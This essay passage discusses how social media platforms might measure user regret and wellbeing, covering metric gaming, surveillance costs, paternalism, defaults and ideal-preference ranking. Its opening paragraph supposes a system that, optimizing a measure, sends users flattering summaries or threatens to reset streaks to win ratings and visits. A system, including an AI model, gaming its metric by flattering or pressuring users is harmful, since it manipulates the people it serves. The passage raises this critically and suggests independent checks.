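A measure can lose its value once a system learns to maximize it. An app that aimed for high next-day ratings could send users a flattering summary each evening of what they had learned. One that aimed for return visits after a break could threaten to reset a streak. Companies also choose the questions. Cunningham and colleagues cite former Facebook employees who said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Random surveys are at least harder for outsiders to exploit than report buttons, which some people use to suppress posts they oppose. Independent researchers could help guard against these problems by checking the results with a measure that the system never trains on.

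Better evidence can also require more surveillance. Studies of regret have collected screenshots and data from wearable sensors, which few people would want a social media company to have. Anwar and colleagues point out that a platform should recommend untempting videos, or none, to a student who is avoiding exam preparation, but the platform would have to know about the exam to do that.

It would also overrule the student, who may have studied all day and earned a break. The strongest reason to leave the judgment to users is that they know what else they could be doing and may value something that no survey measures. A company that decides which of their choices are mistakes could also use that power to promote whatever suits it.

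But offering settings leaves much of the decision to the company. Cunningham and colleagues report that at most a few percent of users adjust how their feeds rank posts. They also cite an internal Meta document showing that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure clearly shows what people prefer, and someone has to choose the default.

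A platform could instead ask people what they would like to want and rank accordingly. In an experiment with 6,488 people, recommendations based on these ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks than ones based on actual preferences, but left people feeling better off and more willing to pay for the service. A platform could also show people their own next-day ratings beside the hours they spent, and let them choose between rankings. Someone who knows they regret using an app and still can't stay away may need something stronger, such as a time limit they set in advance and can't lift on impulse.
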